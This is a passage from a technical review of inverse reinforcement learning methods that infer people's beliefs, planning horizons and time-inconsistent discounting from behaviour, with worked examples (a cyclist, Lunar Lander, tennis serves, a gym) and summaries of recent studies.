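The constant ρ sets how heavily the errors count. If there are too many states to list, the algorithm checks the error only at a random sample of them. Sampling lets the method handle problems with continuous positions and speeds, which Herman's algorithm cannot do.

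Even if the reward is known, a single task is not enough to learn a person's beliefs. The best-fitting beliefs may be that the actions the person takes most often lead straight to the goal. In the extreme case that Reddy and colleagues describe, the person expects to reach the goal whatever they do. A second task with a different goal makes this explanation harder to maintain, because the same action in the same place would have to lead to both goals.

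Counting the unknowns gives a rough idea of how many tasks are necessary. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the beliefs contain 360 free numbers and each observed policy provides 30. Even if the rewards were known, an analyst would need at least 12 tasks to determine an unrestricted set of beliefs.

The other remedy is a prior that limits the kinds of mistake a person can make. It assumes that people confuse one action with another:

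T̂(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

A person who takes action a expects the result of action b with probability f(b|s,a). They may think the left button moves them down, but they can't expect it to take them somewhere no button leads. In the 10-state problem, this restriction cuts the number of unknowns from 360 to 120, so the minimum number of tasks falls from 12 to 4.

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users of a seven-by-seven grid. Each of the 49 squares was the goal of one task, and the users supplied 1,000 demonstrations per task. One user mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another mixed them up differently from place to place. The algorithm recovered beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and much more accurately when the confusion was the same everywhere. The prior also helped in that case, but its effect varied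 when the confusion depended on location.

They then inferred a reward from the confused user's behaviour in new tasks. The standard model, which assumed correct beliefs, failed to recover the reward but succeeded once it used the learned beliefs. A variant of Herman's method, which estimated reward and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct dynamics too difficult to learn. This may be because, as in the cyclist's case, a change in the assumed beliefs can be offset by a change in the reward.

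### Twelve people and a lunar lander

In another simulation, the user steered a point with arrow keys that controlled acceleration, but acted as if the keys set its speed directly, without inertia. The algorithm recovered exactly this false belief. People make a milder version of the mistake when they judge how objects move, so Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on people.

Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards, and each participant attempted each task five times without assistance. The game's physics depends on seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random settings of these numbers and represented a player's beliefs as a mixture of the 100 settings. Game speed mattered far more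 than the other six numbers. The players' choices made most sense for a game slower than the real one, with weaker forces and a craft that takes longer to fall.

The researchers used the fitted beliefs to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the software calculated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it closest to there. With this help, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18.

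These results show that the fitted beliefs are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reflexes, however well they understood the physics. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The experiment provides little evidence about reward inference in people, because the game's rewards were known throughout.

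The success depended on having few beliefs to learn. In the continuous tasks, the models of the internal dynamics had at most seven parameters. Reddy and colleagues say larger models would need a better way to rule out implausible beliefs. Earlier work they cite, on students playing educational games, restricted the problem further by choosing from a fixed list of possible misconceptions.

### Assuming that people are roughly right

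If no task has a known reward, an analyst can instead assume that people's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this assumption into a joint estimate of reward and beliefs. They maximise the average, over recorded steps, of

log π(a|s; r, T̂) + λ log T̂(s′|s,a)

The second term contains T̂ where Herman's likelihood has T, so observations of what happened count as evidence about what the demonstrator expected. The parameter λ represents how accurate the analyst thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. Wei and colleagues include this prior because without it, the data could not distinguish between "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics". They say it only partly solves the problem.

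The cyclist example shows the limits of learning beliefs along with the reward. Suppose the analyst records 100 evenings, with 66 trips into the yard and a shut gate on 33 of those trips. If the yard's reward is free, any belief fits the choices once the reward adjusts, so the prior alone determines the estimated belief. The estimate moves to the belief the prior favours most, which is the true one half, and the yard's reward rises to about zero. This happens for any λ above zero, and the result is the standard model's compensating reward.

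If the analyst fixes the yard's reward at its true value of −1, the estimated belief depends on λ. It is close to the correct one in eight when λ is near zero, and one half when λ is very large. With λ = 1 it is 36%, which is neither what the cyclist believes nor how often the gate is shut, and the predicted share of evenings in the yard is 51% instead of 66%. So to choose λ, the analyst has to know roughly how mistaken people are before measuring it.

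Setting λ too low also distorts both the fitted beliefs and the reward. Wei and colleagues simulated a demonstrator crossing a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner, and fitted the model to 100 recorded journeys. The set-up gave the demonstrator no false beliefs, but with λ = 0.001 the fitted beliefs included many diagonal moves that the grid doesn't allow. Most of these pointed towards the goal, so the fitted model accounted for the demonstrator's progress partly through optimism. The model also spread the reward over distant squares and gave the true goal a weight of only 0.21, when the correct weight was 1. The weight rose to 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10, and the impossible moves became rarer.

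Wei and colleagues mainly want to train robots, and for that a high λ has a useful side effect. The prior keeps the beliefs close to the facts in situations that the recordings cover. Elsewhere the beliefs are free, and the fitting process makes them as pessimistic as possible. A robot that plans with such beliefs avoids unfamiliar situations, which is sensible when it has little data. On MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, their two algorithms beat the alternatives in six of nine settings and came very close in two more, using ten expert demonstrations for each. But these scores measure how well the trained robot moves, not how well the method recovers anyone's beliefs. In a model of a person, the pessimism would be an artefact, because the model would attribute bad expectations to people about places they had never visited. Wei and colleagues leave biased human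 demonstrators to future work.

### Tennis players who want to win

In professional tennis, the reward is hardly in doubt. The server wants to win the game, so economists can assign 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and use the server's choices to study their beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) does this using records of whether top players aimed their serves to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body.

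The beliefs are the server's estimates of the chance of landing a serve in each direction, and of winning the rally if it lands. These can depend on the score and on the last two first serves, which makes 324 situations and far too many probabilities to estimate separately. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the beliefs with 32 parameters and add one more for the amount of noise in the choices. Under the model, a player who often serves to an opponent's strong side must expect to win points that way.

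They fit the players' choices and the results of the points jointly, with the same beliefs in both parts of the likelihood. This matches the objective of Wei and colleagues with λ = 1, so it pulls the estimated beliefs towards what happened on court. If anything, that should make players look better informed than they are.

The estimates still differ from the real odds. In eight of the ten pairings of elite players that Anderson and colleagues study most closely, a model of a rational player with possibly false beliefs outperformed an unrestricted description of the data on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In the best-fitting models, the players' choices are close to optimal given their estimated beliefs, but well short of optimal given the real odds. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against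 Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions according to the real odds. They found significant room for improvement in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they analysed, and attribute it mainly to incorrect beliefs rather than an inability to optimise.

The gains are so large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games. The calculation also assumes that the receiver does not adapt, though Anderson and colleagues say that receivers eventually would.

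A more basic difficulty is that the beliefs estimated from these data depend on how far ahead the model assumes players look. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If the model assumes that he plans for the whole game, the fitted beliefs imply that he would win only 64%. If it assumes that he thinks only about the current point, they imply 81%. The same serves can therefore be explained by Nadal planning ahead but underestimating his chances, or by him judging his chances accurately but considering only the current point. Anderson and colleagues prefer the shorter horizons in most cases because they fit better, but knowing the reward was not enough by itself to choose between these explanations.

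The estimates also depend on why players vary their serves. The fitted noise is very small, so the model can fit a player who mixes directions only by assigning that player the belief that the directions are almost equally good. A player who knew that one direction was better, but mixed them to stay unpredictable, would appear to have the same false belief.

### Asking people to compare short clips

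All these methods infer beliefs from what people do. Developers also teach AI systems what people want by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. These comparisons raise the same problem, because people judge a clip partly by what they think will happen after it ends.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving to the left edge, away from the treasure. A person who thinks that robots leaving on the left reappear on the right will prefer this clip, because it looks like a short cut. Some methods assume that people score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. If the person is wrong about the grid and the learner is not, such a method makes the same mistake as in the canal example and infers that the left edge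 itself is rewarding.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score for a clip:

score = Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum covers the steps that the clip shows, and V(s_T) is what the person expects to gain after the clip's last state, s_T. The learner estimates r and V as separate functions and does not require V to be accurate. This can separate goals from beliefs because the person sees what happens during the clip and only has to predict what comes after it, so their false beliefs affect V but not r. In the robot example, the learner attributes the person's enthusiasm for the left edge to a high expected value there rather than to a reward.

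Comparisons of this kind also help detect potential shaping, which shifts reward between states without affecting ordinary choices. The shift changes a clip's score by the potential of its first state, once V has adjusted to cancel the rest. Comparing two clips therefore reveals the shift only when they start in different states.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, any r and V that reproduce all of a person's comparisons yield a reward that ranks long-run outcomes as the person would. One condition is that the person does not expect the events in a clip to permanently change the distant future. They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but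 the method recovered the same reward from both.

Reducing the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips. Learning was slower when people's expectations about the future weighed more heavily in their choices. Pairs of clips that ended in the same state reduced the problem, because V(s_T) is then the same for both and cancels. Analysts can therefore keep beliefs out of the data by showing people such pairs.

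The simulated people chose by exactly the rule the method assumes. If real people ignore the future and judge only what they see, V is zero everywhere and the method still works. But if they score each action against the best alternative, and are wrong about which alternative is best, the method recovers the wrong reward. Whether it works therefore depends on how real people judge clips, which can't be learned from a simulation.

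*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. It first assumes that the analyst knows exactly how they do this. Even then, two different ways of valuing the full behaviour can lead to identical feedback. The paper proves that the extent of this ambiguity doesn't depend on what the people want, so an analyst who knows their beliefs can work out whether feedback could determine the reward before collecting any.

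An analyst who can't determine a person's beliefs can still ask which predictions hold despite the uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for AI systems. It considers all the internal models of the world that are compatible with an agent's past behaviour, and works out which actions the agent might take when conditions change. The cyclist enters the yard on 66% of evenings, and only the yard's reward and the odds the cyclist assigns to the gate being shut are unknown. If the cyclist learned how often the gate is really shut, that 66% could change to anything between 34% and 88%.

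## How is a limited planning horizon modelled and estimated?

A cyclist may know exactly how often the gate is shut and still enter the yard too often because they don't plan past the junction. Researchers model this short-sightedness by stopping the soft Bellman recursion after a few steps, lowering the discount factor, or capping the computation that a planning algorithm may use. They often call each of these a planning horizon, although the three methods predict different behaviour.

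### Windows, discount factors and budgets

To truncate the recursion, the analyst runs it for a fixed number of steps, h, and ignores everything later:

Q₁(s,a) = r(s,a)

Qₖ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[log Σₐ′ exp Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′)], for k = 2, …, h

The demonstrator samples an action from a softmax over Qₕ, takes it, and plans again h steps ahead from the new state. Engineers call this a receding horizon because the end of the plan moves one step later with each action.

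A lower discount factor still counts all future rewards but gives later ones smoothly less weight. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 points is worth 5.12 points if it arrives after 3 steps and 3.28 if it arrives after 5. With a four-step window and no discounting, the same reward is worth 10 points after 3 steps and 0 after 5. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reproduce a window, because the powers of γ never reach zero.

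The two models can also disagree about whether people change their minds. Suppose someone can head for 6 points three steps away or 10 points five steps away. With γ = 0.8, these are worth 3.07 and 3.28, so the larger reward is slightly better. It stays better as both get closer, because the ratio depends only on the two-step gap between them. A planner with a four-step window counts 6 and 0, and sets off for the 6 points. If both rewards are still available two steps later, the same planner counts 6 and 10 and changes course. (Hyperbolic discounting produces the opposite switch, from the larger reward to the nearer one.)

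The cyclist's choice at the junction is too simple to show any of this, because its consequences end one step later. A one-step window and a discount factor of γ = 0 both predict that the cyclist chooses the yard on 73% of evenings. A discount factor of 0.25 predicts 66%, the same share as the false belief in the earlier example. If the analyst knows neither γ nor the yard's reward, a share of 66% is compatible with any reward from −1.34 (if γ = 0) to 0.01 (if γ = 1). If the window is unknown instead of γ, only those two end values are possible, because the cyclist either considers the gate or doesn't.

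The reward log π fits the same choices for any planning window, just as it does for any beliefs or discount factor. Any estimate of the horizon therefore depends on restricting the reward or on using data from several people or environments.

The length of the window is also hard to interpret without knowing what the planner assumes about the time after it. The recursion above assigns no value to that time, but a planner could use an estimate instead, such as a chess player's impression that a position looks good. If the estimate exactly equalled the true soft value, every window would give the same action values as full planning, so a short window changes behaviour only to the extent that the estimate is wrong.

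A cap on computation limits how much an agent can search. A chess player who can examine 100 positions may follow one forcing line ten moves deep and barely examine the alternatives. How far this player looks ahead depends on the position, and the quality of their choices depends on both how hard the problem is and what is at stake.

### Inferring how much computation someone used

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a walker who can collect either a blue star or an orange one. In one maze, both stars are easy to reach and the walker goes to the orange one. In a second maze, the orange star is just as close as before but the route to it is harder to find, and the walker goes to the blue one. No reward function makes an optimal planner do both. Adding softmax noise doesn't explain the change either, because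 the best route to each star is worth the same in both mazes. A walker with a limited search would behave this way.

Their model gives each person or group i a distribution over budgets β, and adds up the probability of each action over all the budgets that could have produced it:

log L = Σ log Σ_β p(β|ηᵢ) π(a|s; r, β)

The parameters ηᵢ describe how often the group uses each budget, and the analyst estimates them along with the reward. Estimating them would normally require a separate planning run for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point, so one run to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

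Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents in a maze with five exits of unknown value. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged the positions at the edge of their search by a rule of thumb that the analyst knew. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed depth of 20. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, though some errors would remain even with the true rewards, because the agents chose their moves by softmax. So even in a simulation with the right planning algorithm, a good estimate of the budget didn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward.

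The other two tasks used human data. In one, a game played by 948 pairs, a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the other player, such as avoiding "purple" because it would also fit a second colour. The fitted budgets suggested that speakers reasoned this way only in the hardest rounds, and that the least successful pairs never did. However, predictive accuracy gives these findings little support. A model without any such reasoning identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time, while the budget model scored 84.0% with games grouped by the players' skill and 82.7% with games grouped by difficulty.

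For chess, the researchers trained a network on about 6 million moves to judge positions and suggest likely human moves, and then fitted budgets to another 75,000 moves. Without search, the network predicted 42.1% of moves. A fixed budget of 100 search steps raised this to 43.6%, and budgets that varied with the players' ratings raised it to 44.2%. These gains are small, but as expected, the budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. The link with time is the best evidence here that the budget measures thinking, because the rules of the game set the time limit independently of the model. But the reward was already known, since chess players want to win, and the researchers learned the value of positions before fitting the budgets. The experiment therefore can't show that a budget and an unknown reward can be learned together.

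### Ten steps on Google Maps

A short horizon can also save computing time. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, wanted to learn route preferences on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Running the soft Bellman recursion over such a network takes a lot of computation. A deterministic planner, which finds the single best route, takes much less but accounts less well for the variety of real routes.

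Receding horizon inverse planning uses the soft recursion for the first h steps and the deterministic planner for the rest. A longer horizon brings the method closer to the standard model, and a shorter one brings it closer to ordinary route-finding. Kim and colleagues report that a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one.

The result suggests that modelling noise in choices more than ten steps ahead makes little difference. It doesn't show that drivers look only ten road segments ahead, because the deterministic planner evaluates the whole remaining route from the edge of the window, so the model driver still plans all the way to the destination.

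The complete system improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. That gain also reflects a compressed road graph, parallel training across regions, and a very large reward model (360 million parameters, according to Rawat and Rust), so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the horizon. It also doesn't measure how accurately the method recovers preferences.

### What identifies a discount factor?

An analyst can learn how much people care about the future by looking for something that changes their future payoffs but not their present ones. Suppose a notice at the junction tells the cyclist whether the gate is shut on one evening in two or one in eight this week. The notice doesn't change the effort of riding through the yard, so if the cyclist believes it, it can affect their choice only through the future payoffs they expect.

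Economists call the assumption that present payoffs are equal in two states an exclusion restriction. In this example it gives the equation

change in the log odds of the yard = γ × (½ − ⅛) × 2.69

where 2.69 is the cost of meeting a shut gate. An analyst who knows the penalty for turning back can calculate that cost from the cyclist's choices at the gate. If the share of evenings in the yard rises from 41% to 66%, the log odds rise by 1.01, and γ must be 1. If the notice has no effect, γ must be 0.

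Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that every exclusion restriction gives an equation with the discount factor as its only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions, but sometimes more than one. For example, suppose that on some days an action also brings 4 points at the next step and takes them back at the step after. If this raises the action's log odds by 0.75, then 4γ − 4γ² = 0.75, which holds for both γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.75. Both values fit because an impatient person cares a little about the gain and hardly at all about the repayment, while a patient person cares a lot about both, and the two mostly cancel.

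The restriction also has to be true. If the notice puts the cyclist in a better mood for riding through the yard, the analyst will mistake the effect of that mood for patience. The equation also assumes exponential discounting, but someone with a four-step window would respond fully to a payoff three steps away and not at all to one five steps away. The first response would imply γ = 1 and the second γ = 0, so measuring effects at several delays can reveal that exponential discounting is the wrong model. Discount functions with more parameters need more restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two for a function with two unknown parameters.

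Another approach is to observe several people who want the same thing but differ in patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, estimate one shared reward and a separate discount factor for each person. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, so the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 unknown rewards, shared by everyone. Each person supplies 40 equations, one for each state and action, and adds 10 unknown state values. For any guess at the discount factors, two people give 80 equations for 30 unknowns, and three give 120 for 40. As the surplus of equations grows, a wrong guess becomes less likely to satisfy them all.

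Yao and colleagues checked this on three small simulated problems, in which demonstrators chose, for example, between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With three demonstrators, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had a reward that reproduced the behaviour. With two demonstrators, in the simplest problem, every combination they tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. So observing people with different horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors only if there are enough people. Rawat and Rust make the claim without this important condition.

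Fitting is also harder when the discount factors are unknown. With known γ, maximum likelihood and maximum causal entropy give the same reward weights. Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence no longer holds when the discount factors must be estimated, and that the model with the highest likelihood may fail to reproduce the behaviour. Their likelihood discounts later actions by the same γ that is being estimated, so a lower γ can raise the likelihood merely by making those actions count for less. They therefore search over discount factors in an outer loop and solve a maximum causal entropy problem for each candidate.

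In practice, the algorithm matches the feature totals only approximately, so it accepts more combinations than the exact equations would. A companion algorithm, for demonstrators who never make random errors, recovered the order of the discount factors in all three problems but not their exact values. The order shows who is more patient, provided that everyone has the same reward. If two people want different things, the method will attribute that difference to patience too.

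### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

All the models so far give a person either a fixed horizon or a fixed distribution of budgets. Earlier experiments that Kim and colleagues cite suggest that foresight also depends on the situation. People plan less far ahead under time pressure, for example, and may stop exploring a line of play once it leads to a large loss. In a study released in November 2026, Kim and colleagues tried to infer these changes in foresight along with the reward.

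They started from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the participants', and its output supplies the reward. As the policy learns to collect that reward, its actions become harder to distinguish from the participants'. Adversarial IRL uses the same softmax rule as the standard model but can learn from simulated play, without a list of all states.

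Kim and colleagues replaced the single policy with several, all trained on one shared reward. Each policy π^h adds up the reward explicitly over h steps and uses its own learned estimate, called a critic, for the time beyond them. After training, the researchers froze the reward and the policies and fitted a router, a small network that gives each depth a weight p(h|s) in each state. The final prediction is a weighted average:

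π(a|s) = Σₕ p(h|s) πʰ(a|s)

The data came from two computer games. In one, 52 people tried to cross a series of roads within 30 seconds without being hit, and the model's planning depth could be 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, with depths of 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on street maps and traffic scenarios left out of the fitting.

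The table gives the share of held-out actions to which each model assigned the highest probability, and the average negative log probability of all held-out actions (lower is better).

| Model | Crossing: correct | Crossing: −log probability | Highway: correct | Highway: −log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One depth only | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
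| Depth weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth weights change with the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

State-dependent foresight raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the crossing task and 9 on the highway. Simulated pedestrians trained by the ordinary method had a safe-crossing rate 27 percentage points higher than the participants', and state-dependent foresight reduced this gap to 8 points.

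The two middle rows show that changes in depth from one state to the next account for only part of the gain. On the crossing task, a single policy with a depth of 5 gave most of the improvement in accuracy. Letting the weights change within an episode, instead of fixing them at its start, added 3 percentage points there and about 4 on the highway.

Averaging several policies would probably help even if depth had nothing to do with it. The ordinary model's score of 15.67 on the crossing task corresponds to a typical probability of one in six million for what people did, so the model was extremely confident and often wrong. An average of four policies gives a very low probability only to actions that are very unlikely under all four. In one training run on the highway task, giving the four policies equal weight in every state captured two thirds of the gain in accuracy over the ordinary method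 and 97% of the gain in log probability. None of the reward-learning baselines averages several policies of the same depth, so the experiment can't show how much of this benefit comes from differences in depth.

The imitation model, which predicts actions directly from states without a reward or planning, had the best scores on both tasks. Its accuracy on the highway task is less impressive than it looks, because participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out states, and a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have been right that often. Every reward-learning model in the table was less accurate than this constant guess on the highway task.

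### What the better fit implies about the reward

The predictions improved greatly, but the inferred reward changed little. For each participant, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards that the old and new methods gave to every action in the training states. The correlation averaged about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards also differed when the same method was trained twice from different random starts. On the highway, the correlation between two such runs was about 0.87 for the new method and 0.83 for the old one, so changing the model of planning had no more effect than retraining. On the crossing task, the figures were 0.80 and 0.85. The change of method had some effect there, since the correlation between methods was lower than the correlation between two runs of the new method for 46 of the 52 participants.

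The gain in fit therefore came mostly from a better account of how people turn rewards into actions. It gives little reason to prefer the new reward to the old one, because the two were similar even though the old method made far worse predictions. This similarity is also weak evidence that either reward is correct. Both methods learned from the same data, used reward networks of the same size, and received the same extra rewards or penalties at the end of an episode, so they could easily share an error. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of a participant within one environment, and don't claim that it is the true reward or that it would carry over to different dynamics.

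The reward does contain information about people's preferences that the imitation model lacks. The researchers divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the pedestrian was on a road and how close the cars were. Both learned rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. The model can explain this as people wanting to cross but waiting because of what might happen next, whereas an imitation model would capture only the waiting. Testing that explanation requires checking the model's predictions in new conditions, not just in held-out episodes of the same game.

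### How far to trust the inferred depths

In this model, a policy with a depth of 2 still takes account of rewards more than two steps away, because its critic estimates them. Depth controls how much a policy learns from rewards it has observed and how much from the critic's estimate. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were exact, depth would make no difference to the expected training signal. The trained policies do behave differently, however. Near a car, the deeper pedestrian policies wait less and step back or sideways more, and the deeper highway policies brake more. But the router selects whichever policies best match a person's actions, so it may label someone short-sighted simply because they wait a lot.

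The researchers summarise each person's changes in foresight by the depth shift, which is their average depth near a vehicle minus their average depth in safer states. If this measures a stable trait, retrained models should rank the participants in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between training runs was 0.53 on the crossing task but only 0.20 on the highway, so one run is a poor guide to how an individual driver compares with the others. Averaging over three runs is more reliable, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.76 for the crossing task and 0.50 for the highway.

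Most of this instability seems to come from training the reward and the policies, because the router is much more consistent when the policies stay fixed. On the crossing task, refitting the router from a different random start reproduced the ranking of depth shifts with correlations above 0.9. The researchers also generated artificial behaviour from fitted models and tried to recover the depth shifts behind it. True and recovered values correlated at 0.90 for the crossing task and 0.77 for the highway. These tests reused the policies that had generated the behaviour, so they don't show that the full method can recover the foresight of someone whose policies are unknown.

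Averages over all participants are more stable than individual estimates. In every run, inferred depth fell near vehicles on the crossing task and rose near them on the highway, although in one of the three highway runs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People may adapt their foresight to the task, or the directions may differ because different actions distinguish deep from shallow policies in each game.

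Kim and colleagues also report correlations with questionnaire scores. People with higher anxiety scores had less variable depths on the crossing task (r = −0.30, p = 0.03), and more impulsive people had larger depth shifts on the highway (r = 0.29, p = 0.048). Controlling for game performance raised the correlation with impulsivity to 0.42 but weakened the one with anxiety to −0.23, which was no longer statistically significant.

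The anxiety result also depends on how long the researchers trained the router. With the version that predicted held-out choices best, the correlation was only −0.08. It grew to −0.34 with twenty times the training used for the main result, by which point overfitting had made the router's held-out predictions much worse. When the researchers simulated participants whose mix of depths was the same in every state, they still found a correlation of −0.24, so a link with anxiety could appear even if nobody's foresight changed from one moment to the next.

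## What changes when the person's discounting is inconsistent over time?

At lunchtime the cyclist thinks the whole trip through, knowing how likely the gate is to be shut, and decides to take the road home. At six, at the junction, they turn into the yard instead, because the effort of the road is now immediate while the shut gate is still one step away.

The standard model can't produce this change of mind, because exponential discounting keeps the relative value of two future options the same as they approach.

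### Why plans reverse

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where k sets how steeply the weights fall. With k = 1, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The first step of delay removes half of a reward's value, the second removes a third of what is left, and the third a quarter. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The present-bias factor β, between 0 and 1, scales down every delayed reward, and δ is an ordinary discount factor.

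Suppose the cyclist has β = ½ and δ = 1, and leave noise aside. At the junction, the road costs 2 points now. The yard costs 1 point now and an expected 1.5 later, which counts half, so its total is 1.75 and the cyclist prefers the yard. At lunchtime, every cost of the trip lies in the future and counts half. The road then costs 1 point and the yard 1.25, so the cyclist plans to take the road. Any β below ⅔ produces this reversal.

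Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat such preference reversals as the defining feature of present bias. They cite the economist Richard Thaler's example, in which people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Exponential discounting never produces reversals, but every other set of discount weights does for some choice of rewards.

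### Joining a gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a person who can join a gym or stay at home. Joining has a reward of −1. A member can then exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home, which has a reward of 0. Exercising also gives a reward of 30 one step later. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

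Before joining, the person values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 for staying at home. After joining, the person values exercise at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A behavioural model has to specify how the person deals with this conflict. A resolute planner sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so they join and exercise. A naive planner makes a new plan in every state and wrongly expects to keep to it, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated planner foresees going home and doesn't join.

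To write down their action values, let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Let Vₙ(s; π) be the value of following policy π from state s as seen n steps earlier, so that the first reward has weight d(n), the next d(n+1), and so on. Then:

Resolute: Q(s,t,a) = d(t) r(s,a) + E[max_π Vₜ₊₁(s′; π)]

Naive: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[max_π V₁(s′; π)]

Sophisticated: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V₁(s′; π\*)]

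For the resolute planner, t counts the steps since the start of the task. For the sophisticated planner, π\* is the policy that takes the action with the highest Q in every state and splits ties evenly. (The printed definition of the resolute values in Skalse and Abate omits the weight d(t) on the immediate reward. Without it, the resolute planner would leave the gym without exercising, contrary to their own description.)

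The planner with a four-step window, who changed course once the larger reward entered the window, is naive in this sense. The planner gives rewards a weight of 1 inside the window and 0 beyond it, and reapplies these weights after every move.

Applying the softmax to these values, with a temperature of 1, gives a Boltzmann-rational version of each planner:

| Planner | Value of joining | Joins | Value of exercising | Exercises after joining | Does both |
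|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% | 64% |
| Naive | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% | 20% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% | 7% |

The sophisticated person wastes fewer membership fees than the naive one but also exercises less often, because foreseeing a lapse doesn't prevent it.

The resolute planner may behave differently in the same state at different times. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between 2 points now and 3 points a step later. A resolute planner who faces this choice at the start takes the 2 points, because the 3 points are worth only 1.5. One who reaches it two steps into the task values the 2 points at 2/3 and the 3 points at 3/4, and so waits. An analyst who models a resolute planner therefore has to record the time since the task began as well as the state.

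Suppose an analyst observes the naive person and assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. This model predicts the choice inside the gym correctly, because it also gives the benefit a weight of ½ there. But its planner foresees going home, so joining is worth only its immediate reward. To match a joining rate of 73%, the analyst has to set that reward to +1 instead of −1. The model then fits the behaviour exactly, but it implies that the person likes joining the gym for its own sake and has no strong wish to exercise.

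With the true reward of −1, the same exponential model fits the sophisticated person exactly, so in these data a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter is indistinguishable from an impatient exponential discounter.

An analyst who knew the weights 1/(1+t) could still make the error. If they wrongly took the naive person to be sophisticated, they would have to set the reward for joining to +1. The inferred reward depends on how the person expects to behave later, as well as on how they discount.

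### Why one value per state is not enough

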